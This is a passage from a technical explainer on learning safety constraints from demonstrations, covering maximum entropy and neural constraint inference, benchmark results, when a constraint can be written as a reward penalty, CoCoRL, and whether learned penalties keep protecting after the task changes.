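The algorithm also missed some true constraints. Demonstrations give almost no evidence of a rule that doesn't hinder the demonstrator. For example, one missed constraint forbade moving diagonally up and to the left, away from the goal. An agent heading for the goal would hardly ever make that move anyway, so its absence was only weak evidence of a constraint.

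Scobee and Sastry then tested the method on people. Sixteen volunteers walked to a fixed goal past an obstacle on the floor, and the researchers mapped their paths onto a grid of one-foot squares. To get the nominal reward, they had applied maximum entropy reward inference to walks across the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle of the floor. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares, but those made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three squares where there was nothing to avoid. With a lower threshold, it might have marked the whole obstacle, but it might also have marked more squares falsely.

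This case was favourable because the researchers could measure behaviour before and after the obstacle appeared, so a change in the paths was good evidence of a new constraint. An observer who sees the walker only after the flowerbed is in place has no such baseline and has to assume what the reward is.

The formula is exact only when each action has only one possible outcome. The method also requires every demonstration to respect a constraint fully, so one careless step into the flowerbed in a thousand walks would prevent the algorithm from ever forbidding the flowerbed.

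### Learning a constraint function

Considering states and actions one by one is impractical when there are many of them, and impossible when they vary continuously, as a robot's joint angles do. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list of forbidden states and actions with a neural network. For each action in each state, the network outputs a number ζ between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted and 0 means forbidden. Multiplying these numbers along a trajectory gives it a score, which is used instead of Scobee and Sastry's yes-or-no test.

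Training alternates between two steps. In the first, a policy learns to earn as much of the known reward as it can under the current constraint. In the second, the network changes to make the demonstrations more likely. The direction of that change is:

(average of ∇ log ζ over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇ log ζ over the policy's own trajectories)

Here ∇ log ζ is the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises log ζ fastest. The update therefore raises ζ where the demonstrator goes and lowers it where the policy goes. The two terms cancel where both go equally often. When they cancel everywhere, the policy visits the same places as the demonstrator, apart from any differences the network cannot represent.

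In the walker's case, the first policy mostly takes A, which the demonstrator never does, so ζ falls along A. The next policy has to avoid A and mostly takes B, as the demonstrator does. It still occasionally takes C, which pushes ζ down somewhat along C too. To counter this, Anwar and colleagues add a term that pushes ζ towards 1, which favours forbidding as little as possible.

The first step is to solve a constrained problem. The network's output never quite reaches 1, so no policy could meet a budget of zero, and Anwar and colleagues use a very small budget instead. They enforce it with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that sets the penalty for each unit of cost. Training raises the penalty while the policy is over budget and lowers it when the policy is under. Because retraining the policy is slow, they reuse each policy for several updates of the network, reweighting its trajectories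 to correct for the mismatch, and retrain once the policy is too far out of date.

The method needs only a simulator in which the policy can act, not a formula for how the environment works. Anwar and colleagues tested it on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which earn reward for moving. Both can move backwards more easily than forwards, so the researchers forbade them to go more than three units back. In a third test, an agent was supposed to drive around a track but could earn more by moving on and off the same rewarded tile. In all three tests, the method produced policies that performed as well as the experts.

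A simpler method did equally well in those tests. It trains a classifier to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's and adds the logarithm of the classifier's output to the reward. But the results differed when Anwar and colleagues reused the constraints learned on Ant for two other agents, a small robot rewarded for moving in a circle and an Ant with two disabled legs. Only the agents using the maximum entropy constraints reached expert level. Agents using the simpler method's constraint committed no violations but earned less reward than agents trained with no constraint. Anwar and colleagues suggest that this constraint forbade too much. A constraint can therefore be wrong even if an agent trained with it matches the demonstrator in one task.

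### Comparing the methods

Early researchers mostly tested their methods in environments they had designed themselves. Liu, Luo and colleagues built a common set of tests in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Five use simulated robots with a limit on where they may go. Two use motorway traffic recorded in Germany, with a top speed of 40 metres per second in one and a minimum gap of 20 metres in the other. The surrounding cars follow the recorded tracks of human drivers, but the demonstrators are trained agents that know the true constraint. The researchers could not use human demonstrators because nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers obey, which would leave no correct answer to score against.

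The benchmark compares four methods:

- The classifier method learns to separate expert behaviour from the learner's and uses the result as a constraint.
- The adversarial method adds the classifier's logarithm to the reward, as in Anwar and colleagues' comparison.
- The maximum entropy method is Anwar and colleagues' own.
- The variational method, which the benchmark introduced, learns a range of plausible values for how permissible each action is, where the others learn a single estimate.

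These are the percentages of test runs in which each learned policy violated the true constraint:

| Test | Classifier | Adversarial | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 47 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 58 | 100 | 73 | 39 |
| Walker robot | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 84 | 42 | 88 | 59 |
| Motorway speed | 33 | 14 | 31 | 24 |
| Motorway gap | 33 | 19 | 41 | 31 |

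No method was best throughout. The adversarial method had the fewest violations on the motorway, but it drove badly, with rewards of −19.3 in the speed test and −17.0 in the gap test, compared with −0.9 and 4.6 for the variational method. A policy that achieves little can easily stay within the rules, so a low violation rate has to be judged together with the reward.

The 40 per cent figure for maximum entropy on Half-Cheetah seems to conflict with Anwar and colleagues' success on the same robot with the same boundary. But the two results are hard to compare, because the benchmark changed some of the rewards in its robot tasks and counted runs with any violation, whereas Anwar and colleagues counted violations per time step. The benchmark does at least show that an apparently successful method can fail often under slightly different conditions.

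Liu and colleagues also used the benchmark to test the effect of demonstrators breaking the rules, by introducing violations into 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the demonstrations. As the share rose, the learned policies violated the constraint more often and earned less reward. The maximum entropy method was the most robust, but even its performance dropped considerably at 80 per cent. When the researchers combined the two motorway constraints, the violation rates stayed about the same but the policies earned much less reward.

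### Where the methods stand

Later research has relaxed many of the original assumptions. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists 18 main methods, of which 14 handle continuous states and actions and 13 handle environments with random outcomes. Six of the 18 are designed for demonstrations that cover only part of the environment.

The survey describes a remaining problem with the likelihood. When the policy and the demonstrator visit the same states, the update pushes ζ down for the policy and up for the demonstrator, which slows training and can mark safe states as forbidden. A 2024 method by Peng and Billard looks for reliably unsafe states before training the network.

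Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, object to multiplying ζ across the steps of a trajectory. A hundred steps that each score 0.99 have a product of only 0.37, so a long, good trajectory can look dubious, which encourages overcautious behaviour. A single step that scores 0.5, however, only halves the trajectory's weight. With β at 1, about 0.7 of extra reward offsets this, so a policy may risk a doubtful step for enough reward.

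Their alternative scores individual steps. In states that resemble the demonstrations, an action earns the task reward. In unfamiliar states, it receives a safety penalty, and training limits the action's value to about that of the nearest demonstrated step. A policy that strays into unfamiliar states can therefore still gain reward by returning, whereas a score for the whole trajectory would already have marked the trajectory as unsafe. The method learns how to act safely, but it does not produce a constraint that anyone could inspect or give to another robot.

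A policy in training has to visit forbidden places before the network can learn that the demonstrator avoids them. This is harmless in a simulator but may not be on a real robot. Zhang, Chou and Chiu note in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) that even methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings have needed some recordings from policies that might break the constraint. They add that the neural methods offer few guarantees of finding the right constraint.

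Like Chou's earlier work, their solution uses trajectories that would earn more reward than the demonstrations. First, they use the safe demonstrations to train a model of how the robot moves. Then they use the model to generate such trajectories by slightly varying each demonstration. Because the demonstrator didn't choose these variations, they serve as examples of constraint violations, without anyone having to violate a constraint to produce them. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at any constrained optimum, provide a second source of evidence. Roughly, if a small change to the demonstration would raise the reward, a constraint must prevent that change, and it must be one whose limit the demonstration reaches.

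Zhang and colleagues report that, on several simulated robot control tasks, their method learns safer policies than the best existing methods that learn from recordings. It depends on a model of the robot's movement that is learned only from the demonstrations, so the model is most reliable close to them. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot could follow some variation of a demonstrated trajectory, the observer would mistake that variation for a better option the demonstrator passed up, and infer a constraint from it.

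Other work does not assume that the observer knows the reward or that all demonstrators share it. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sorts the demonstrations into groups, infers separate reward weights for each group, and looks for the constraints that all of them respect. If some walkers like short routes and others like scenic ones, but none crosses the flowerbed, the method could in principle separate the common rule from the individual tastes.

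### What carries over from reward inference

Maximum entropy constraint inference takes its assumption that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational directly from reward inference. The update to the neural constraint also resembles the update to a reward's weights, since both compare the demonstrator's averages with the current model's and stop when they match.

Both kinds of inference can also take the form of a game. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the game for constraints. One player looks for a constraint that the learner violates more than the expert does, and the other looks for the policy that maximizes the known reward without violating any constraint more than the expert does.

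The new element is the known reward, which lets the observer work out how much the demonstrator gave up. Without it, the observer could not identify a better option that the demonstrator passed up. Chou and colleagues say they assume a known cost function because, if the constraint were just one more penalty, an observer could not tell whether a movement avoided the penalty or served the demonstrator's original aim. Under this assumption, however, any error in the reward can lead the observer to infer a false constraint. If the walker takes B because they enjoy the path, an observer who is sure that only length matters will conclude that A is forbidden.

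Reward inference computes the learner's policy by solving an ordinary decision problem for the current reward. In constraint inference, the policy must also satisfy the current constraint. For a hard constraint on a small grid this is easy, because the learner can delete the forbidden actions and solve what remains. With a neural constraint and a budget, training has to find the constraint, the Lagrange multiplier and the policy together, because each depends on the other two. This is slow and can be unstable, and some researchers have asked whether ordinary reward inference could achieve the same result.

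## When a constraint can be written as a penalty in the reward

A walker who never crosses the flowerbed behaves like someone with an enormous dislike of crossing it, while one who crosses it one day in ten behaves as if the dislike had a particular, moderate strength. This suggests that an inferred constraint may just be an inferred preference expressed as a penalty. If so, an observer could learn the penalty and add it to the known reward instead of solving a constrained problem.

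### A penalty that keeps growing

In the maximum entropy model, a hard constraint multiplies the weight of each trajectory by 1 if it is allowed and by 0 if it isn't. A penalty p on crossing the flowerbed instead multiplies the weight of route A by e⁻ᵖ. As p grows, e⁻ᵖ approaches 0 and the two models converge. With β at 1, a penalty of 5 gives B a probability of 0.844 and a penalty of 10 gives it 0.8805, while forbidding A gives it 0.8808. At a penalty of 10, the walker still crosses the flowerbed about once in 3,400 walks.

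Reward inference moves towards this limit even if it isn't designed to look for a constraint, because with ten B's, a larger penalty always fits better. The improvement shrinks as crossings become less likely, so a computer will stop at some finite penalty, which depends on the stopping rule or the prior.

But a single crossing rules out a hard constraint on A. For nine B's and one A, the best-fitting penalty is about 4.07.

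The neural version of constraint inference already uses something like a penalty. Anwar and colleagues multiply a trajectory's weight by ζ at each step, which has the same effect as subtracting −log ζ from the reward. The amount subtracted grows without limit as ζ approaches 0. In their survey, Liu and colleagues derive this form from the log barrier, a standard device in optimisation that replaces a hard boundary with a penalty that rises steeply near it.

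### The price of a budget

Budget constraints need a different argument, because the demonstrator does sometimes incur the cost. Write J(policy, r) for a policy's expected total reward and J(policy, c) for its expected total cost. The aim is to find the policy with the highest reward among those whose cost is at most b. Choose any number λ that is zero or more, and give every policy, including those over budget, this score:

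J(policy, r) − λ × [J(policy, c) − b]

For a policy within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so the policy's score is at least its reward. The highest score of any policy is therefore at least the reward of the best policy within budget. This bound holds for every λ, and it is tightest at the λ that makes the highest score as low as possible, which is the Lagrange multiplier.

The walker with a budget of 0.1 crossings per walk takes A with probability q and B otherwise. The expected reward is −4 + 2q and the expected cost is q, so the score is −4 + 2q − λ(q − 0.1). If λ is 1, the best q is 1 and the score is −2.9. If λ is 3, the best q is 0 and the score is −3.7. The best score is lowest at λ = 2, where every q scores −3.8. This equals the expected reward of the best policy within budget, which crosses on one walk in ten.

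Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general conditions under which the two values coincide. Rewards and costs must be bounded, and at least one policy must stay strictly below the budget, which is known as Slater's condition. Reward and cost are totals over the same steps, so the score can also be written as:

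J(policy, r − λc) + λb

The last term is the same for every policy, so the best policy within budget is also a best policy for the ordinary reward r − λc, which penalizes each unit of cost by λ.

The penalty makes the right policy optimal, but other policies may be optimal too. At a penalty of 2, an optimal walker is indifferent between A and B, so crossing every day scores as well as crossing one day in ten.

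A Boltzmann-rational walker has no such ties. Liu and colleagues' survey states the constrained problem with a bonus for randomness, which gives this kind of behaviour, and the Lagrange argument still applies. With β at 1, a charge of 4.07 leads the walker to take A on 10 per cent of walks, B on 79 per cent and C on 11 per cent. This is the same 4.07 that reward inference fitted to nine B's and one A. A smaller budget needs a higher charge:

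| Budget (crossings per walk) | Charge per crossing |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4.07 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.47 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.78 |
| None | No finite charge |

The last row is the hard constraint again. No policy can stay strictly below a budget of zero, so Slater's condition fails, and for this walker the penalty has to grow without limit.

### Dropping the multiplier

In 2024, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth used this link to simplify constraint inference in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The usual method solves a problem with three levels:

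max over c, max over λ, min over policies, of [J(demonstrator, r − λc) − J(policy, r − λc)]

The bracketed term is the demonstrator's reward minus the learner's, after subtracting each one's penalty for violations. The learner chooses a policy to shrink this difference, while the observer chooses a cost function and a multiplier to widen it. The budget no longer appears because the formula compares the learner with the demonstrator, whose expected cost replaces it.

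The cost and the multiplier appear only as the product λc. A cost of 1 per crossing with a multiplier of 4 has exactly the same effect as a cost of 4 with a multiplier of 1. If someone has fixed the cost in advance, the multiplier is needed to set its weight. If the observer is learning the cost anyway, they can learn it at the right size and leave the multiplier out:

max over c, min over policies, of [J(demonstrator, r − c) − J(policy, r − c)]

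The theorem is that both problems have the same value if the class of possible costs is a convex cone, which here means that multiplying any cost in the class by any λ ≥ 0 gives another cost in the class. The three-level problem can do at least as well as the two-level one because λ can be set to 1. The reverse also holds, because for any c and λ chosen in the three-level problem, λc is also in the class and can be chosen directly in the two-level problem.

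The remaining problem is reward inference applied to a correction to a known reward. Reward inference is usually written with the policy chosen first and the reward second, so Hugessen and colleagues prove a second result to make this exact. The order makes no difference if rewards and costs are weighted sums of fixed features and the set of policies is suitably closed and bounded. The result as stated also allows negative costs, which would amount to bonuses. In practice, Hugessen and colleagues discourage negative values so that the learned function can only add penalties.

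Many earlier networks fail the scaling condition because they end in a sigmoid, which only outputs values between 0 and 1. Doubling a cost of 0.9 gives 1.8, which such a network can't produce. In the walker example, an optimal learner takes A unless the cost of crossing is at least 2. A sigmoid cost of at most 1 would leave A ahead of B by at least 1 however long the network trained, so the method would need a multiplier to make up the difference.

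A network with a linear output has no such problem, because scaling the weights in its last layer scales every cost. A sigmoid can also be harmless, depending on how its output is turned into a cost. Liu and colleagues' survey mentions one method that uses 1 − ζ as the cost and another that uses −log ζ. The first cost can't exceed 1, but the second can take any positive value, and multiplying it by λ is the same as raising ζ to the power λ.

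Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge that using a convex cone, which leaves costs unlimited, breaks a condition needed for earlier guarantees about how quickly constraint inference converges, but they argue that those guarantees often don't cover large neural networks anyway.

Yue and colleagues, who call the two-level approach inverse reward correction, found a theoretical advantage for it. They derived upper bounds on the number of samples each approach needs to estimate, to a given accuracy, the whole set of corrections or costs that would explain the demonstrator. Ignoring other constants, the bound for costs is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9. To learn a cost, the observer has to estimate which actions would have earned more than the demonstrator's, while a correction only has to make the demonstrator's policy optimal. Upper bounds don't show how many samples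 a method needs in practice, but the correction also converged faster in their four small grid worlds, as long as the environment stayed the same.

### Tests on robots

Hugessen and colleagues tested their method on the five simulated robots from the benchmark by Liu, Luo and colleagues. They trained each version for five million steps with five random seeds, and compared the results with those of the benchmark's maximum entropy and adversarial methods. They measured the share of runs with any violation and the "feasible reward", the reward earned before the first violation.

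The basic version has a linear output clipped to between 0 and 20. Clipping technically breaks the scaling condition, but the researchers also rescale the rewards, which should keep the necessary costs within range. The full version makes three changes:

- It replaces clipping with a function that shrinks negative outputs, and adds a term that keeps costs low on the demonstrator's own steps.
- It predicts future reward and future cost with separate networks, because the reward stays fixed during training while the cost keeps changing.
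- It periodically resets the last layer of the network that predicts costs, so that early training does not leave it stuck.

The researchers summarised performance across the five robots with four statistics, such as the mean and the median. The basic version had a significantly lower violation rate than the maximum entropy method on three of the four statistics. Its feasible reward was generally higher, though not always significantly. The full version was significantly better on all four statistics for feasible reward and on three for violations. Most of the gain over the basic version came from the first change. Separate networks and resets helped only slightly, and only when used together.

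The evidence is weaker when each robot is considered separately. In three of the five tasks, at least one version earned clearly more feasible reward than the maximum entropy method while violating constraints at a similar rate. In the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped on both measures, and results varied a lot between seeds.

In the benchmark, the maximum entropy method had been the most robust to demonstrators who break the rules, so Hugessen and colleagues repeated that test on Half-Cheetah. Their full version earned more feasible reward than the maximum entropy method whether 20, 50 or 80 per cent of demonstrations contained violations, though the difference was significant only at 20 per cent. Both methods had violation rates near zero. The adversarial method earned no feasible reward.

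These results are good evidence that the multiplier is unnecessary in such tasks, but weaker evidence that removing it caused the improvement, because the new method also trains its policy with a different algorithm from the one the benchmark used. When Hugessen and colleagues ran the maximum entropy method with their own algorithm, it did poorly under all six combinations of learning rates they tried. They conclude that reward inference can compete with constraint inference, but do not claim that it is always better. Reward inference was at least easier to set up, since they tuned only the cost network's learning rate, choosing from two values for each robot.

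*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a later post by the same team, applies the method to Duckietown, a small-scale environment for research on self-driving robots. The known reward was for speed, and the method had to infer the rule of staying in the right-hand lane. The demonstrator was a steering program that had access to the exact positions of the robot and the lanes. The researchers trained each policy for four million steps with three seeds and evaluated it over 50 episodes.

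They compared the new method with three alternatives. Policies trained on a human-designed reward and on a reward inferred from scratch both stayed in the lane fairly well but hardly moved. A policy rewarded only for speed drove well but often left its lane. The new method also drove well, and on a large loop it spent nearly twice as much time in the lane as the speed-only policy. But it spent more time outside the lane than the policy with the human-designed reward. The inferred rule therefore improved the driving but did not work as a firm limit, even in the environment where the policy learned it. On a physical robot, the best of the three trained policies managed a few successful turns of a small loop.

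### One number or two in language models

Developers of language models can likewise train a model on a single reward that covers both helpfulness and harm, or learn a reward and a cost separately. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, learns a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm from people's comparisons of answers. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) write in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* that training then maximises the reward while holding the cost below a threshold. They report that this reduced harmful outputs more than training on a single reward did, with no significant loss of helpfulness.

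Safe RLHF's setup is a constrained Markov decision process, but it learns the cost from comparisons rather than from demonstrations. A comparison specifies the options, whereas a learner given a demonstration has to infer what else the person could have done. Safe RLHF therefore shows that a separate cost can be useful, but provides no evidence that one can be recovered from demonstrations.

Chua and colleagues propose a framework that learns a reward and several costs, each with its own limit, from both good and bad demonstrations. A bad demonstration might be a reply that insults the user. Bad demonstrations make the inference much easier because they are examples of violations, so the observer no longer has to reason from a better option that the demonstrator passed up.

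Their experiment is much simpler than the framework. An agent reads a description of its position in a 5-by-5 grid, such as "You are in room (x, y)", and has to reach the opposite corner without entering a danger cell. The researchers fixed the reward in advance, at 1 for reaching the goal, and learned only the probability that each move is a violation. They then trained the agent on the reward minus half this probability, so the learned constraint acts as a fixed penalty. If the only way to the goal led through a single danger cell, the agent would still gain by crossing it, since reaching the goal in eight steps gives a discounted reward of about 0.93 and the penalty is at most 0.5.

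They tested a simple table-based agent and one built on DistilBERT, a small language model. An agent can violate the constraint several times in one run, so the average can exceed 1:

| Agent and constraint | Runs that reached the goal safely | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|
| Table, learned | 21% | 0.83 |
| Table, none | 16% | 1.76 |
| Table, written by hand | 21% | 1.10 |
| DistilBERT, learned | 20% | 0 |
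| DistilBERT, none | 30% | 1.34 |
| DistilBERT, written by hand | 90% | 0.08 |

With the learned constraint, the language model committed no violations but reached the goal in 20 per cent of its runs, compared with 90 per cent under the hand-written constraint. The learned constraint may have kept the agent safe largely by preventing it from making progress towards the goal. When the researchers added a second danger cell and continued training with new demonstrations, the language model's results stayed the same. The table-based agent's violations rose to 1.52 per run, still fewer than the 2.59 without a constraint. Learning which cells to avoid is still far from learning what a language model should refuse to say.

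### A known reward and a single task

The equivalence assumes that the observer knows the reward r. Behaviour depends only on the total r − c, so the observer can't isolate the penalty c without knowing r.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* drops this assumption. In its test, simulated walkers cross a 6-by-6 grid of grass, rocks, water and ordinary ground. Half prefer grass and half prefer rocks, but none may enter the water. The reward has a weight for each type of terrain, including water, so the model can account for nobody entering the water either by giving water a very low weight or by forbidding the water cells. The walks alone don't show which is correct, for the same reason that a large enough penalty on A looks like a rule against it. The paper keeps constraints separate, arguing that a simple reward with a few clear constraints explains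 behaviour better than a single reward that has to represent both preferences and constraints, which can become complicated and brittle.

The equivalence also holds for only one task at a time. For the optimal walker, the right penalty was 2 because B is two units longer than A. If repairs to the path made B five units long, the same budget of one crossing in ten would require a penalty of 3, and a penalty of 2 would no longer keep the walker off the flowerbed.

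Hugessen and colleagues accept this. They say that the learned cost equals the one from ordinary constraint inference up to a constant factor, so a designer can use it as a constraint in a new task but has to find a new multiplier there. Liu and colleagues object in their survey that recovering the original cost from a corrected reward requires the original multiplier, and that finding that multiplier is as hard as solving the constrained problem. But the unknown factor need not matter if the designer measures the budget in the same units as the learned cost. If the learned cost is 2 per crossing, a demonstrator who crosses once in ten walks incurs an average cost of 0.2 per walk, and the designer can use 0.2 as the budget in the new task. The designer still has to solve a constrained problem for each new task, which the two-level method avoided in the original task.

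## When a learned penalty does not protect as a constraint does

A penalty learned in one task reflects what the demonstrator could have gained there by breaking the rule. Suppose an exactly optimal walker takes B ten times, and the observer explains this with a penalty of 3 for crossing the flowerbed. Later, the walker has to carry a heavy suitcase, which triples the cost per unit of length.

| | A | B | C |
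|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, penalty of 3 | −5 | −4 | −6 |
| Suitcase, penalty of 3 | −9 | −12 | −18 |
| Suitcase, flowerbed off limits | not allowed | −12 | −18 |

On an ordinary day, an agent with the penalty and an agent with the constraint both take B. With the suitcase, the agent with the penalty crosses the flowerbed, because −9 is higher than −12, while the agent with the constraint still takes B. If the walker was following a rule, crossing the flowerbed was the wrong choice, even though the penalty was consistent with all ten walks.

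Crossing saves two units of length, so a penalty of 3 keeps the agent off the flowerbed only while each unit walked reduces its reward by less than 1.5. The ten walks set no upper limit on the penalty, so the observer could choose 100, which would work until that reduction reached 50. A large penalty is often good enough for a rule without exceptions, provided the designer knows roughly how much an agent could ever gain by breaking the rule. But the designer can't learn this from the demonstrations, and many methods of reward inference produce moderate penalties. A huge penalty also can't replace a budget, since it would prevent the one crossing in ten that the budget allows.

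### One budget and two tasks

Lindner and colleagues prove two propositions about what goes wrong with budgets, and a single-state problem illustrates both. An agent chooses between action a, which has reward 1 and cost 1, and action b, which has reward 0 and cost 0. The average cost may not exceed 0.5, so the best policy takes each action half the time.

An observer who doesn't know about the budget might look for an ordinary reward that would make this policy optimal. If *a* had the higher reward, the only optimal policy would be to take *a* every time, and likewise for *b*. So the mixture is optimal only if the two actions have equal reward. But then every policy is optimal, including always taking *a*, which has an average cost of 1, twice the budget.

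The first proposition states the general result that, in some constrained problems, any reward an observer could infer from the optimal behaviour also has optimal policies that break the constraint. In the example, an agent could still satisfy the constraint by breaking ties cautiously, since "always b" is within the limit. Lindner and colleagues' proof rules this out by adding another cost, which only b incurs, with the same limit of 0.5. The even mixture is then the only policy allowed, so any agent that doesn't randomise breaks a constraint.

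The proposition applies to agents that maximise the inferred reward and accept any policy that does so. A Boltzmann-rational agent would choose evenly between tied actions and stay within the budget, but it can be relied on to stay within the budget only in the task where the observer fitted the reward. For a walker with β = 1, a penalty of 4.07 kept crossings to 10 per cent of walks in that task. With the suitcase, the walker crosses on about 87 per cent of walks under the same penalty.

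The second proposition concerns a penalty shared between tasks. Let a pay 2 in another task, with the same cost and the same budget. The best policy is still an even mixture, so the penalty has to make a and b tie in both tasks. The table shows what an optimal agent does under three different penalties on a:

| Penalty on a | When a pays 1 | When a pays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and b tie | always a, over budget |
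| 1.5 | always b | always a, over budget |
| 2 | always b | a and b tie |

No single penalty works for both tasks, even though the observer knows both rewards exactly. A penalty that is too small leads to violations, and one that is too large leaves some of the budget unused.

Scaling the penalty separately for each task solves this. If the penalty for a is 1 in both tasks, multiplying it by 1 in one task and by 2 in the other produces both ties. This is consistent with the earlier result that one merged penalty is enough for a single task. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) learn one constraint from several tasks. They point out that the impossibility result doesn't apply to their method because it scales the constraint differently for each task, and add that this is why ordinary reward inference on the pooled demonstrations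 isn't enough.

Scaling the penalty produces the right ties, but the agent still needs to know the budget to break them and to find the multiplier for a new task.

For an optimal walker, a fixed penalty can match a budget of one crossing in ten only because the walker can randomise. *Position* (2025), which argues for replacing fixed penalties with constraints in deep learning, gives an example where randomising isn't possible. The task is to minimise cos(x), for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) no higher than a limit. The best answer is the x at which sin(x) just reaches the limit. Replacing the limit with a penalty of c × sin(x) moves the minimum to one end of the range. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit, and for c above 1 it is at 0, which is far more cautious than necessary, so no value of c gives the right answer. *Position* adds that checking whether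 a problem behaves like this requires knowing how the objective and the constraint trade off near the limit, which means solving the constrained problem first.

### Mixing behaviour that is known to be safe

Lindner and colleagues propose an alternative called Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), which needs neither a penalty nor the demonstrators' rewards. It relies on the fact that if two policies each keep their expected cost within a limit, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between them does too, because its expected cost is the average of theirs. The same holds for any other mixture.

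CoCoRL describes each demonstrator by their average features and treats every mixture of these averages as safe. Suppose one walker always takes B, with an average length of 4 and no crossings, and another crosses one day in ten, with an average length of 3.8 and 0.1 crossings. An agent with a suitcase can choose the best policy whose averages are a mixture of these two, but it won't cross more than one day in ten, however heavy the suitcase is.

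The method first computes the safe set, which is the convex hull of the demonstrators' feature averages. It then describes the edges of that set as costs and budgets. Finally, it solves the resulting constrained problem for any new reward the designer supplies. The number of inferred costs needn't match the number of true ones.

The safety guarantee requires that the true costs be weighted sums of the features and that every demonstrator stay within budget, but the demonstrators don't have to be good at their tasks. Lindner and colleagues also prove that the safe set can't be any larger without further assumptions, because for any policy outside it, some set of rewards and constraints would explain all the demonstrations and forbid that policy.

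The proof that the method eventually finds the best safe policy assumes that the demonstrators are either optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and that their rewards come from the same distribution as the new rewards. The number of demonstrations needed depends on how many corners the true safe set has. With four constraints, that number is on the order of 16 for four features and 256 for nine.

The researchers compared CoCoRL with three versions of reward inference and one method based on imitation. The first version inferred a separate reward for each demonstrator and added their average to the new reward, in the hope that the individual goals would cancel out and leave the shared constraint. The second inferred the individual rewards and a shared penalty together. The third received the demonstrators' true rewards and had to learn only the shared penalty, which made it the most direct test of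 the second proposition. The imitation method stored the demonstrators' exact policies and chose whichever scored best on the new reward.

The first tests used 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and limits on how often the agent could visit 10 of the cells. The researchers repeated each test with 100 random seeds. They tried the learned constraints in three settings: the original one, one with new goals, and one where moves always succeeded, although the constraints had been learned where 20 per cent of moves were random. CoCoRL was safe in all three and approached the best safe reward as the number of demonstrations grew. No version of reward inference was reliably safe, and the version given the true rewards earned a high reward but broke the constraints. Imitation did exactly as well as CoCoRL in the first two settings but became unsafe when the effects of the moves changed. A stored policy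 can incur different costs in a new environment, whereas CoCoRL stores limits on the costs and looks for a new policy that meets them.

The other tests simulated a car at a four-way junction, with synthetic demonstrations and five random seeds. The constraints allowed the car to speed in up to 20 per cent of steps, drive too close to other cars in up to 20 per cent, leave the road in up to 10 per cent, and collide in up to 5 per cent. "Safe" meant staying within these limits, which would be unacceptable on a real road. In one test, the demonstrators turned left or right and the learner had to go straight on. In another, the surrounding drivers were defensive in the demonstrations and aggressive in the evaluation.

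CoCoRL stayed within the limits throughout, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned high rewards. It was safe partly because the car stopped before the junction, earning nothing, when the optimiser couldn't find a policy in the safe set. The policies from reward inference earned decent rewards and usually avoided crashes, but they ignored limits that conflicted with the reward, such as those on speed and distance. They broke the constraints much more often after the task changed, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size, as Lindner and colleagues suggest.

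Kim and colleagues object that a learner that can only replay mixtures of earlier behaviour "cannot meaningfully generalize" and may do very badly on a new task. In the junction test, the car went straight on although no demonstrator had, which seems to answer this objection. But the researchers had simplified the inference by using only the four features that describe unwanted events, leaving out the direction of travel. They say the method also works with all nine features, but then needs more demonstrations, and more varied ones, to learn that the other features are harmless.

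The walker example shows how much the safe set depends on the choice of features. If the features are length and crossings, and every demonstrator takes B, the safe set contains only policies with an average length of 4 and no crossings. When B floods, route C is outside the set because it is too long, even though it has no crossings. If crossings are the only feature, C is inside the set. Leaving out length therefore amounts to assuming that length can't be dangerous. The method also doesn't encode that fewer crossings are better, so if all the demonstrators cross on between one and two days in ten, a policy of never crossing is outside the set.

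Kim and colleagues infer more from the same behaviour by assuming that they know the rewards and have a reasonable class of possible constraints. This lets them learn from the higher-reward options that nobody took. Lindner and colleagues prove that the safe set learned by their method, CoCoRL, can't be enlarged, so inferring more requires some such assumption. CoCoRL is the better choice when the rewards are unknown and violating a constraint would be worse than doing nothing.

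### Moving a correction to a new environment

Yue and colleagues' bounds suggested that learning a reward correction needs fewer samples than learning a cost. They also compare the two after the environment changes, and show that a correction can stop protecting when the rewards change.

Their worked example is a grid two cells wide and five high. The agent starts at the bottom of the left column, the goal is at the top of the same column, and a forbidden cell lies halfway between them. The goal pays 10 and γ is 0.7. From the cell just below the forbidden one, going straight up would be worth 4.9 without a correction, and going around through the right column is worth about 2.4. A correction of −3 on the forbidden cell lowers the direct route's value to 1.9, so the agent goes around.

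The reward for reaching the goal then rises to 20. The direct route is now worth 6.8 even with the correction, while the way round is worth about 4.8, so the agent goes through the forbidden cell. Yue and colleagues also make some moves unreliable, which lowers the value of the way round to about 4.0, but doubling the reward is enough by itself to send the agent through the cell. To keep the agent out, the correction has to be at least 2.5 in size when the reward is 10 and at least 5 when it is 20. A hard constraint that removes the cell needs no adjustment when the reward changes.

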